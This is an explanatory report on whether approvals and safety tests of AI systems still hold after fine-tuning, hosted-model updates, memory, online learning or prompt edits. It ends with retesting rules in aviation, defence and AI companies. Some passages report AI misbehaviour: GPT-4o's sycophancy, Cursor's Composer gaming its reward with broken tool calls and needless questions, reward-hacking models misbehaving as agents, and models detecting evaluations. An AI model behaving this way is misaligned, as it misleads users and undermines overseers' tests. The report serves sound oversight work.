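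Kaplan's own experiments show that a safety test can easily miss the damage done by fine-tuning. Kaplan fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason in writing before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions with answers, varying the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice from none to all. Kaplan then asked each model 30 questions, each worded six ways, about whether it would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task required. An answer counted as aligned only if the model declined. The models also answered medical questions that were not in the training data.

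| Share of harmful advice in the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning on (percentage points) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Fall in aligned answers, reasoning off (percentage points) | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

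The falls are measured against the same model fine-tuned only on correct advice. The model trained on 75% harmful advice was indistinguishable from that baseline with reasoning on, but gave harmful answers to 42% of the medical questions with reasoning off. A few hundred tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning were enough to hide most of the effect, and even meaningless filler instead seemed to hide some of it.

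This matters for approvals because operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money. A hospital could fine-tune a model, test and approve it with reasoning on, and later change that setting to save money without realising that the change is dangerous.

Few customers would train on such bad data, though, and Kaplan tested only small models. The evidence on harmless fine-tuning is weaker here. After training on correct advice alone, the model refused 79% of clearly harmful requests, down from 87%, but the test included only 35 such requests, so the drop could easily be noise.

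### Hosted models that change under the same name

Unlike fine-tuning by the customer, a supplier's update can change a model without the customer knowing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how suppliers update weights, safety policies and servers while the endpoint, the address to which the customer's software sends requests, stays the same. The customer may then get less accurate answers, refusals of requests that used to work, or output in a format that its software can't read.

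Early measurements compared versions that the supplier had labelled as different. In the best-known case, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large changes on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for unannounced changes. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" to a hosted model and recorded the probabilities it gave to the most likely first tokens of a reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers counted only large, sudden shifts.

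The researchers watched 189 endpoints from 10 providers for varying periods over more than four months, and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. That is roughly one change per endpoint every 14 months. They found no suspected changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download the weights. The researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

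The method is very sensitive, but it can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and it doesn't measure whether the answers got worse. One of the 37 changes was probably only a superficial difference in how the provider converted text into tokens.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of how chatbots respond to delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The researchers had a language model play a user with such ideas in 20-turn conversations, and scored the chatbot's replies. In October 2025 they tested ChatGPT-5 through its API, the connection software developers use, and compared the results with an existing benchmark's August results on the same 14 opening prompts. Bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, outweighed good behaviour, such as pushing back, by about ten to one in August, but good outweighed bad by a similar margin in October,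 although the model name was the same.

ChatGPT-4o, the older model, scored about the same both times, so a difference in the testing probably doesn't explain the change. The newer model's endpoint had a name ending in "latest", so careful customers should have known that OpenAI might update it. Still, anyone who had rejected the model in August, or approved it in October, would have been relying on a result that was soon out of date.

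A supplier can also make a model worse without changing its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how this happened to its Claude models in August 2025. A routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and two days later the share of misrouted requests reached 16% in the worst hour. A separate mistake in the server settings occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Engineers exposed a third fault when they corrected a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit calculations on one type of chip. This fault sometimes made the software pick the next word from the wrong candidates.

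Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users noticed it, but the symptoms differed by user and by day, and the complaints at first looked like the usual variation in feedback.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of an update that passed its tests but failed in service is a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the failure, which was sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

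OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it trained the model further on examples of good responses, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that score well on a mixture of signals. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

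Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy.

The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

- Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
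- OpenAI ran its safety evaluations, which could block a launch but concentrated on harm by malicious users.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to some users and compares their reactions with those of others, people seemed to like it.

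None of OpenAI's launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems. Some experts felt a vague unease, but the company chose to rely on its good test results.

The A/B test most resembled an operational test, since ordinary users tried the model in ordinary conditions. Despite these realistic conditions, it failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and a sycophantic model does well on that measure, at least for a few days. OpenAI admitted in its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

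OpenAI began the release on April 24 and finished it the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model praised almost any idea users put forward, and that users had seen it support delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI confirmed that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the harm, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started a rollback to the previous version, which was possible because it still had that version and trusted it. The rollback took about 24 hours, and the episode lasted less than a week.

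OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effects to be subtle. Afterwards it promised to announce even subtle updates, add tests for sycophancy, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results look good. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became, so outsiders can't tell how large a change the tests missed.

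### Edits to instructions and settings

OpenAI's Sunday-night repair shows how quickly a few lines of text can change a model's behaviour for everyone, and that speed also makes such edits risky. Chauvin and colleagues recount that three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Two incidents were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update.

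Well-intended changes can also make a system worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes the company made to Claude Code, its programming agent, in spring 2026. On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. Users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

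On March 26 Anthropic changed the software to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug made it repeat the deletion at every later turn. The agent kept working while losing the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. When engineers later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

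The changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version, because they had often been using one with experimental features.

### Memory and learning from use

Memory and retrieval change a system without changing its weights. The software saves notes or documents and later adds some of them to the model's input. In the drone, for example, a soldier could add a photograph of a new type of tractor to the library of reference images and mistakenly label it a truck. The model file would be identical to the one that passed in the spring, but the system might now flag tractors across the valley.

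Few studies have measured how much accumulated memory affects a chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Kirgis and colleagues suspected that memory could reinforce delusions, but they couldn't test this because they held every conversation in ChatGPT's temporary mode to keep one from affecting the next. This is good experimental practice, but it differs from the experience of someone who has used the same chatbot for a year.

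In a related experiment, Kaplan inserted 100 earlier medical exchanges before each question, written as if the model had given the answers itself. Even when all of those answers were harmful, the model's behaviour on the other questions hardly changed. That is mildly reassuring, but the model had reasoning switched on, a setting that had hidden most of the effects of fine-tuning.

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that may show "adaptiveness after deployment". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) interpret this to include the accumulation of memory. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts. Whether gradual change requires a new approval is a separate legal question. Dated copies of the memory store would at least let an operator reconstruct what stored information was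 available to the system when it made a mistake.

Some developers now also update a product's weights using data from its use. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, uses people's interactions with its coding agent, Composer, to train it, and can produce a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) every five hours. The company described this process in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of DS, a data science site. Someone could test each checkpoint as a separate version, but at that rate a two-week field trial could span 67 of them.

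The method seems to work. According to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for programmers, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the model also learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work, by sending broken commands to its tools and putting off difficult edits with unnecessary questions. Such tricks could have wider effects. As Kaplan recounts, MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated ways. Further safety training made it behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

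### When the model stays the same

An operator could forbid all of these changes and still see different results. The drone's precision, for example, was far lower in emptier areas, even though the drone had not changed. If an enemy started parking trucks inside barns, the drone's recall would fall just as it would after a bad update.

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give changing inputs and contexts as one reason to keep measuring systems after release. Tests in controlled settings can't reproduce the range of real use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robotics research, makes a similar point about robots. Their sensors can slip out of calibration, their owners can give them new tasks, and the people around them can start to behave differently. Any of these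 changes can undermine test evidence that was sound when it was collected.

The way people use a system changes as well. OpenAI noted in 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. A flattering answer about a birthday poem does little harm, but the same tone could be dangerous with someone who is thinking of stopping their medication. The same level of sycophancy had therefore become riskier, even without any change to the model.

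### What a ban on changes would cost

A strict freeze after approval would block rollbacks and repairs as well as bad updates, because all of them change the system. Under such a freeze, OpenAI would have had to leave the sycophantic model in service, and Claude would still be putting stray Thai characters into its answers.

A freeze would also keep out better models. After Anthropic found the bug that deleted Claude Code's old reasoning, it gave the faulty code to two versions of its automated reviewer. Given enough surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not. A team that had approved only Opus 4.6 would have kept a reviewer that missed the bug.

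A newer model can behave much better than an older one. Kirgis and colleagues found that, on the ChatGPT website, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per reply as ChatGPT-5, after weighting each instance by its severity. But even ChatGPT-5 averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply, and OpenAI can only remove that fault by changing the model again.

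## What does a passed test show about the next version?

Developers often have good reasons to change a system after approval, so operators need to know how far an old test result still applies. That depends on what the result showed about the tested version.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the drone's software combines its flags from one pass over a site, such as a farmyard, and marks the site on the map as "occupied" or "clear". A pass produces many images, so these marks can be much more reliable than the flags on single images. In the trial, the unit searches 300 sites and the software marks every one correctly.

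Let p be the probability that the software marks a site wrongly. If the trials are independent, the chance of n correct marks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. With 300 clean trials, the upper limit is about 1%.

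The 1% figure is an upper limit on the error rate, not an estimate of it. Software that was wrong at 0.5% of sites would have a 22% chance of getting through 300 sites without a mistake. At 1% the chance falls to 4.9%, and at 2% to 0.2%. The "95% confidence" attached to the limit describes how reliably such a test exposes software with an error rate of 1% or more, not the probability that this drone's error rate is below 1%. To calculate that probability, the testers would also need to know how good the software was likely to be before the trial.

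Drug companies use the same rule when a possible side effect never appears in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups of patients. A clean result looks weakest for subgroups. If only 30 of the drone's 300 sites were tested at dusk, the limit for dusk is about 10%. The spring trial had no snow, so the rule gives no limit for snow.

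One wrong mark in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the testers would need about 473 sites with only that one mistake to get back to 1%. Very low limits require a lot of testing even without mistakes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) discusses a RAND Corporation calculation that a self-driving car would need 275 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles.

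Software can also pass a test and still have faults. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults were of a kind that caused a failure on average only once in about 5,000 years. Testers will almost never find such faults, and users can usually ignore them, but a later version may trigger one much more often. For example, the drone's map software might crash when it receives a detection of a vehicle touching the very edge of the image. The old model almost never produced such detections, but the new one produces them every day.

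### What the 1% limit assumes

The 3/n rule applies only if the version stays fixed. If the contractor adjusted the confidence threshold after 150 sites, the army would have two clean runs of 150, and each would support a limit of only 2% for its own version.

It also assumes that the trials are independent. If the unit flew over the same 10 farmyards 30 times each, and the result at each farmyard was always the same, the 300 passes would count as only 10 trials, and the limit would be about 26%. Real operation is rarely so extreme, but *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) acknowledges that independence is at best approximate for a car's safety monitor, because one decision often affects the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that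 when results may be correlated, a run with no failures justifies less confidence in some scenarios than a run with a few. A plausible reason is that an unbroken series of passes suggests the results tend to repeat each other.

The conditions must be representative, and for a general-purpose model this includes the mix of tasks. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. The same version would answer about 84% of questions correctly for a user whose work was four-fifths the easier kind, but about 62% for a user with the opposite mix. Prompt format can matter too. Sclar and colleagues, whom Zhao also cites, found that changing only the format of prompts to LLaMA-2-13B could change its accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Testers who always use one format may therefore learn little about how the model performs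 with others.

Someone also has to judge the results correctly. If the soldiers recording the trial missed half of the wrong marks, 300 sites with no recorded errors would support a limit of about 2% instead of 1%.

Finally, the system must behave the same way in the test as in use. The drone might not if, for example, the contractor cleaned its lens every evening of the trial. Rao and colleagues report that researchers have found AI models that can detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently in service. More trials of the same kind don't solve this, because the model could recognise those as well.

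### Why the limit doesn't pass to a new version

All 300 results came from the old version, and they are compatible with any failure rate in the new one. If the contractor accidentally swapped the labels "vehicle" and "no vehicle" in the retraining data, the new model would almost always be wrong, but the spring record would still be accurate for the old model.

To apply old evidence to a new version, testers must also assume something about how the two versions are related. For a truck, physics often supports such an assumption. A slightly thicker brake disc, for example, will stop the truck much as the old one did. Learned models lack a comparable theory. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, an undated web page, explains that this makes it difficult to predict results even for inputs that fall between those already tested,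 because a small change in the input can have a chaotic effect on the output. Predicting how a new set of weights will behave is at least as hard.

A new model can also make existing settings unsuitable. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes models that learn to give a confidence score with each answer. The score isn't a true probability, so engineers have to find a safe threshold by testing and recalibrate it after any change to the model. The drone's old threshold may be wrong for the retrained detector.

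A common premise is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much this premise helps an assessor who believes it but isn't certain. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief and updates it with evidence. To be cautious, they took the worst result compatible with a few stated beliefs. Their assessor starts out 90% confident that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than human drivers. Before the update, the old version needs to drive 69 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human.

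| Assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death that the new version needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The old evidence transfers in full only if the assessor is certain. A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles to the testing required. At 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because only part of the assessor's strong initial belief about the old version carries over. In this model, a very long clean record for the old version eventually weakens the case for the new one, because it increasingly suggests that the old version was almost perfect, and a new version could be worse than that without anyone having noticed.

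Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) write in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that many organisations either reuse old evidence in full or discard it all. They work through an example of partial reuse, in which a car's software stays the same but the season changes from winter to summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, since difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. With that confidence, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace about 120 summer ones, which is a useful saving even though it takes about eight winter scenarios to replace one summer scenario. The confidence also has a better basis than it usually would for a retrained model, because anyone can look up the weather statistics.

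### Counting disagreements between the versions

Testers can replace the belief that an update is harmless with a measurement, the disagreement rate between the two versions. Let d be this rate across all operational inputs. Then:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + d

To see why, take the sites that the new version marks wrongly. The old version was wrong at some of them too, and these can't be more common than the old version's failures. The old version was right at the rest, so the two versions' marks must differ there, and these sites can't be more common than d.

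For the drone, the limit on the old failure rate is 1%. The contractor replays recordings of 1,000 randomly chosen sites from ordinary flights through both models, and the marks differ at 10 of them, or 1%. Another sample might have shown more disagreement, so the 95% upper limit on d is higher, at about 1.7%. Adding the two limits gives a new failure rate of at most about 2.7%.

Each of the two limits has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, and confidence in their sum is at least 90%. Testers who want 95% confidence in the sum can calculate each limit at 97.5%, which raises the sum to just over 3%.

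The main advantage is that nobody needs to know what was really at the 1,000 sites. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, used this in a system that checks each new model before a software team adopts it. They also showed that people can find out which model is better by labeling only the inputs on which the two disagree. For the drone, the army would have to check only 10 sites. If the new model was right at six of them and the old one at four, the new model made two fewer mistakes in 1,000, though a difference that small could easily be chance. With the standard method, Renggli and colleagues would have needed more than 46,000 labels to estimate one model's accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% confidence. When two models differed on no more than 10% of inputs, about 2,200 labels per update were enough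 to compare them with the same precision.

The method has several limits:

- It can't show that the new version is better than the old limit. Even if the two models had agreed at all 1,000 sites, d could still be as high as 0.3%, and the total would be 1.3%.
- It works only for small changes. Renggli and colleagues mention five well-known image classifiers that differed on up to 25% of a standard test set. Adding 25 points to a failure rate produces a limit that is no use to anyone.
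- The old trial and the new sample must come from the same conditions. The army can't add disagreements from winter flights to a limit from spring.
- Replayed video can't show what the new model would have caused the drone to do. If the drone turns back for a second look whenever it flags something, the two models would soon be filming different things.
- The example covers only the software's marks. The analysts also see the individual flags, and extra false ones could tire them even at sites where the final marks agree.

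The inequality still holds for language models, but the randomness in their answers inflates d. If a model changes its answer to 20% of prompts when someone repeats them, the method will add about 20 points to the limit for an update that does nothing. Each later update adds its own d, so the limit keeps loosening.

The army could get a 1% limit for the new version directly by running 300 new trials. Comparing recordings is useful mainly when such trials are slow or expensive, or when the army wants a quick check on whether an update is as small as the contractor believes.

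### Rare and severe failures

d counts every disagreement equally, whether it concerns a parked jeep or a missile launcher. Suppose launchers stand at 5 of every 1,000 sites, and the new model marks all of those sites as clear. That would account for only half of the 10 disagreements. The drone would miss every launcher, but its overall failure rate could still be well under 2.7%.

A sample may contain none of the important cases. If launchers stood at only 1 site in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 sites would have a 37% chance of including none. To show that an update affects fewer than 1 site in 10,000, the contractor would have to compare the two versions on about 30,000 sites and find no disagreements. That result would limit only the effect of the update, which would have to be added to the old version's 1%. Poisoned retraining data could cause a failure this rare.

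Testers can improve on this by looking at each disagreement, which is quick when there are only 10. They also need a separate set of launcher sites for the new version, with 300 clean results on that set to support a limit of 1% for launchers.

### Can a better average replace a new test?

A higher average score is not enough reason to skip repeating the test, because the new model may still do worse than the old one in some conditions. Suppose both models mark the same 10,000 sites, 1,000 of them at dusk, and the retraining footage came mostly from daytime flights. The new model could improve on the daytime sites and get worse at dusk, and its average could still rise.

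| | Old model, wrong marks | New model, wrong marks |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 daytime sites | 90 (1.0%) | 18 (0.2%) |
| 1,000 dusk sites | 10 (1.0%) | 60 (6.0%) |
| All 10,000 sites | 100 (1.0%) | 78 (0.78%) |

The average has improved, but the error rate at dusk is six times as high. The two models may have disagreed at as few as 122 sites, or about 1.2%, so the update would also have looked small. If the army flies over more than about 14% of the sites at dusk, the old model makes fewer mistakes overall. A unit in northern Norway in December would be well above that share.

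An average can also combine different kinds of mistake. If testers record only that a mark was wrong, the new model could raise fewer false alarms but miss more vehicles without anyone noticing. Salako and Muhammad studied similar records, in which a car's log shows that the safety monitor failed but not whether it braked unnecessarily or failed to brake. They found that assessors can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from such data even when trying to use it cautiously.

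The objection is reasonable in some cases. For a spam filter, most mistakes do about the same harm, and a company can measure average performance on the mail its customers receive. If the average improves, the new filter is probably better for most of them. But that average comes from a test of the new version, so the contractor is really arguing that a cheaper test can replace the operational one. For the drone, the cheaper test would need separate results for each important condition and each kind of mistake, with enough trials in each.

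### Can engineers work out what needs retesting?

Engineers who know what they changed can repeat only the tests that the change could affect. This often works well for conventional software. Tools trace which code each test uses, and a "safe" selection method reruns every test that an edit could affect. If the contractor changes only the colour of the drone's map symbols, and no detection code uses the colour settings, the detection results are still valid.

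In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) set out conditions under which reusing old results leads to the same release decision as repeating every check. Most importantly, the team must list everything each check depends on. The team must also record the exact version of each item, and the check must give the same result, or follow the same statistical rule, whenever those versions are the same.

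Lists of a step's inputs are often incomplete. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla replayed 38,083 saved changes from 714 public machine-learning projects that used a tool to rerun a step only if one of its declared inputs had changed. The tool avoided 83.4% of the work. But in 3.3% of the changes, spread across 31% of the projects, it reused an outdated result because unlisted code or settings that the step used had changed. The steps that evaluate a model were the most affected, so the outdated results were often the test evidence itself. When the researchers automatically added the code that each step imports to its list, outdated reuse fell to 0.4% of the changes, and the tool still avoided 81.6% of the work. Public projects may be less careful than defence contractors, and the researchers' analysis probably missed some dependencies.

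Complete lists wouldn't solve the problem for a retrained model. Every output depends on the weights, and retraining can alter all the weights at once, so a correct analysis would show that the contractor must repeat every detection test, and would save no testing. Engineers can't easily read the weights to see what has changed, either. As *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) points out, people often can't interpret the logic that a model has learned from data. A contractor who adds pictures of snow-covered trucks to the training data knows where to expect an improvement, but that is little help in predicting whether the model has become worse at recognising trucks at dusk.

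A change to one known component may still have a large effect on the whole system. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated two-armed robot that puts a peg into a hole. The robot uses separately trained modules for successive phases of the task, such as reaching and grasping. When the researchers replaced only the reaching module with another version, the success rate of the whole task rose by as much as 55 percentage points or fell by as much as 59, depending on the versions involved. They tried to identify the module version that mattered most by measuring how differently the versions behaved on recorded data, which would have taken little effort, but this failed.

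Testing each new module by itself worked better. In 48 simulated decisions about updates, this method agreed with the reference answer 75% of the time, the same as repeating the full test for every update. When the researchers used the full test only for close cases, agreement rose to 81% with half the effort of full testing. Testers can therefore sometimes choose sensibly what to repeat, but Qin and colleagues stress that learned modules have no guarantee like the one code analysis can give. Evidence that a shortcut is safe has to come from experiments. Theirs covered one task in a simulator, and the combined method still got roughly one decision in five wrong.

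Engineering knowledge is most useful where conventional software limits what the learned part can do. If the drone's autopilot enforces a minimum altitude in ordinary code that the detector can't override, the army needn't repeat the altitude tests after retraining the detector. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in self-driving cars, where a fairly simple safety system can stop the car and engineers can verify that system by established methods. But they also point out that a major update changes the rates of both the mistakes that the safety system can catch and those it can't. A filter on the drone that rejects any "vehicle" longer than 30 metres will work just as well after the retraining, but it still can't help when the new model misses a truck.

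## When must a changed system be tested again?

Under the strictest rule, an approval covers only the version that passed the test, so the system must be tested again before use after any change to its weights, settings, tools or stored data. This follows from the statistics, since 300 trials of one version without a failure put no limit on the failure rate of another. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* takes almost the same position on robots. It ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, set of tasks and environment, and warns against assuming that evidence is still valid after a "material change".

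The word "material" makes this position weaker than the strictest one, because somebody has to decide which changes are material. A contractor who is behind schedule has a reason to decide that a change isn't. The strictest rule requires no such decision, but under it an assistant that saves notes about its users would need a new test after every note.

The rule doesn't require a full field trial after every change. If the drone's contractor changes only the colour of the map symbols, an hour of testing at the ground station may be enough.

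Another approach is to let the approval survive changes as long as upkeep continues. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), several of whom work in the Pentagon's AI office, propose this for the Pentagon in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They want any declaration that a system is acceptable to depend on continuing work, including revalidation at regular intervals or after particular events, though someone still has to choose those intervals and events. This resembles the security authorisation, which lasts only while assessment continues.

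### Fixed models in aviation

Aviation regulators have avoided part of the problem by concentrating on models that don't learn in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls these offline and online learning, and its 2024 concept paper on machine learning gives guidance only for offline learning. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which build on that guidance.

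A fixed model changes only when the developer releases a new version. Suppose an airline has 200 aircraft with a camera system that recognises runways. If the model is fixed, all 200 use the same version, and a mistake on one aircraft is evidence about the others. After an incident, investigators can reproduce the error by replaying the video through the same model. If each aircraft learned from its own landings, the airline would soon have 200 versions, none of which anyone had tested. An aircraft that mostly landed in the desert might get worse at finding runways in rain, and its crew might not find out until the next time they landed in rain.

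If airports adopt a new kind of runway lighting, every aircraft with the fixed model may fail in the same way until the developer retrains it. A learning system might adapt sooner, but no one would have checked the result. For a system that can cause a crash, retraining a fixed model seems clearly safer, though slower, at least while regulators have no accepted way to limit how a learning model may change.

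Even aviation regulators don't require every test to be repeated after every change. Under US rules, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength or reliability, and major otherwise. An engineer can often show by calculation that a new seat bracket is a minor change, but can't do the same for a retrained AI model.

### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

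The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets the US military's policy on retesting autonomous weapons. It excludes unarmed platforms such as the reconnaissance drone, whose programme sets its own triggers for retesting under the AI testing manual. If the army ordered an armed version that selects and attacks vehicles without further action by an operator, that version would meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system.

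Under the rule, the military must put "any further changes" made after initial operational testing through "appropriate" test and evaluation (T&E), as well as verification and validation, which check that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose. The aim is to make sure that the weapon's critical safety features still work as well as before. "Any further changes" is as broad as the strictest rule, but "appropriate" leaves the amount of testing open. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation gives directions on how to apply the rule.

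Testers must also look for new operating states. An operating state describes what the system is doing. The armed drone's states, for example, might be searching, tracking, attacking and returning. If the Director requires it, testers must test how the drone behaves in each new or revised state. Changes to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move between states, "may require whole system follow-on operational T&E".

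These triggers suit weapons that follow hand-written logic. If the contractor let the drone attack straight from searching, without tracking the target first, the matrix would change and the case for a full trial would be strong. If the contractor only retrained the detector, the drone could start attacking tractors while keeping the same four states and the same permitted moves between them. The contractor would still have to test the change, but the wording about states would give no clear reason for a full trial.

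Under the stricter reading in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), any change to the operating state, "for example, due to machine learning", would require the weapon to be tested again. But the directive's section on testing never mentions machine learning and, unlike the aviation guidance, has no separate rule for a weapon that learns in service. Taken literally, "any further changes" would require tests after each round of learning, which would make continuous learning impractical. A programme that wanted to allow continuous learning could argue that periodic checks were "appropriate".

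The directive also encourages frequent changes. Testing must confirm that people can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new input data. Before fielding, senior officials must also verify that engineers could correct unintended behaviour in time. An army can update a weapon quickly and still test every update only if the tests are quick too, which is probably why the directive calls for automated tools, such as simulation, wherever feasible.

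A change that needs testing doesn't necessarily need a new approval. Three senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs their approval again only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from before and take it outside the earlier approval. Adding boats to the armed drone's targets would probably require new approval, while retraining it to recognise the same vehicles more reliably probably would not. The directive gives no measure of "substantially", but a working group that includes the test office can advise on whether a weapon needs review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but must now have Congress notified.

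This wording may change, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in July. The deadline passed by the end of September, but no revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 wording is the latest available. Congress may learn of a revision before the public does, because the Secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

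All these rules rely on someone noticing changes after fielding. The directive requires monitoring for changes in the design or the environment that call for more tests. But Eisner reports that in GAO's October 2026 survey of ten military AI projects, three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Not all of the projects were weapons, and some were at an early stage.

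### When AI companies repeat their safety tests

Companies that build general-purpose models test mainly for a few severe dangers. Dangerous-capability tests measure, for example, how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Alignment tests check for tendencies such as deception or sabotage. Within legal limits, each company decides which changed models need these tests.

The early rules set numerical thresholds for retesting. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods), and at least every three months. OpenAI's first framework set the threshold at a doubling, and Google DeepMind's set it at a sixfold increase or three months of progress in fine-tuning. Outsiders could in principle check whether a company had followed such rules.

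Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished its tests three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full abilities. In October 2024 it extended the fixed interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushing them. This is a reasonable trade, since a careless test can miss a dangerous ability, but it also doubles the time in which changes can accumulate before the next test.

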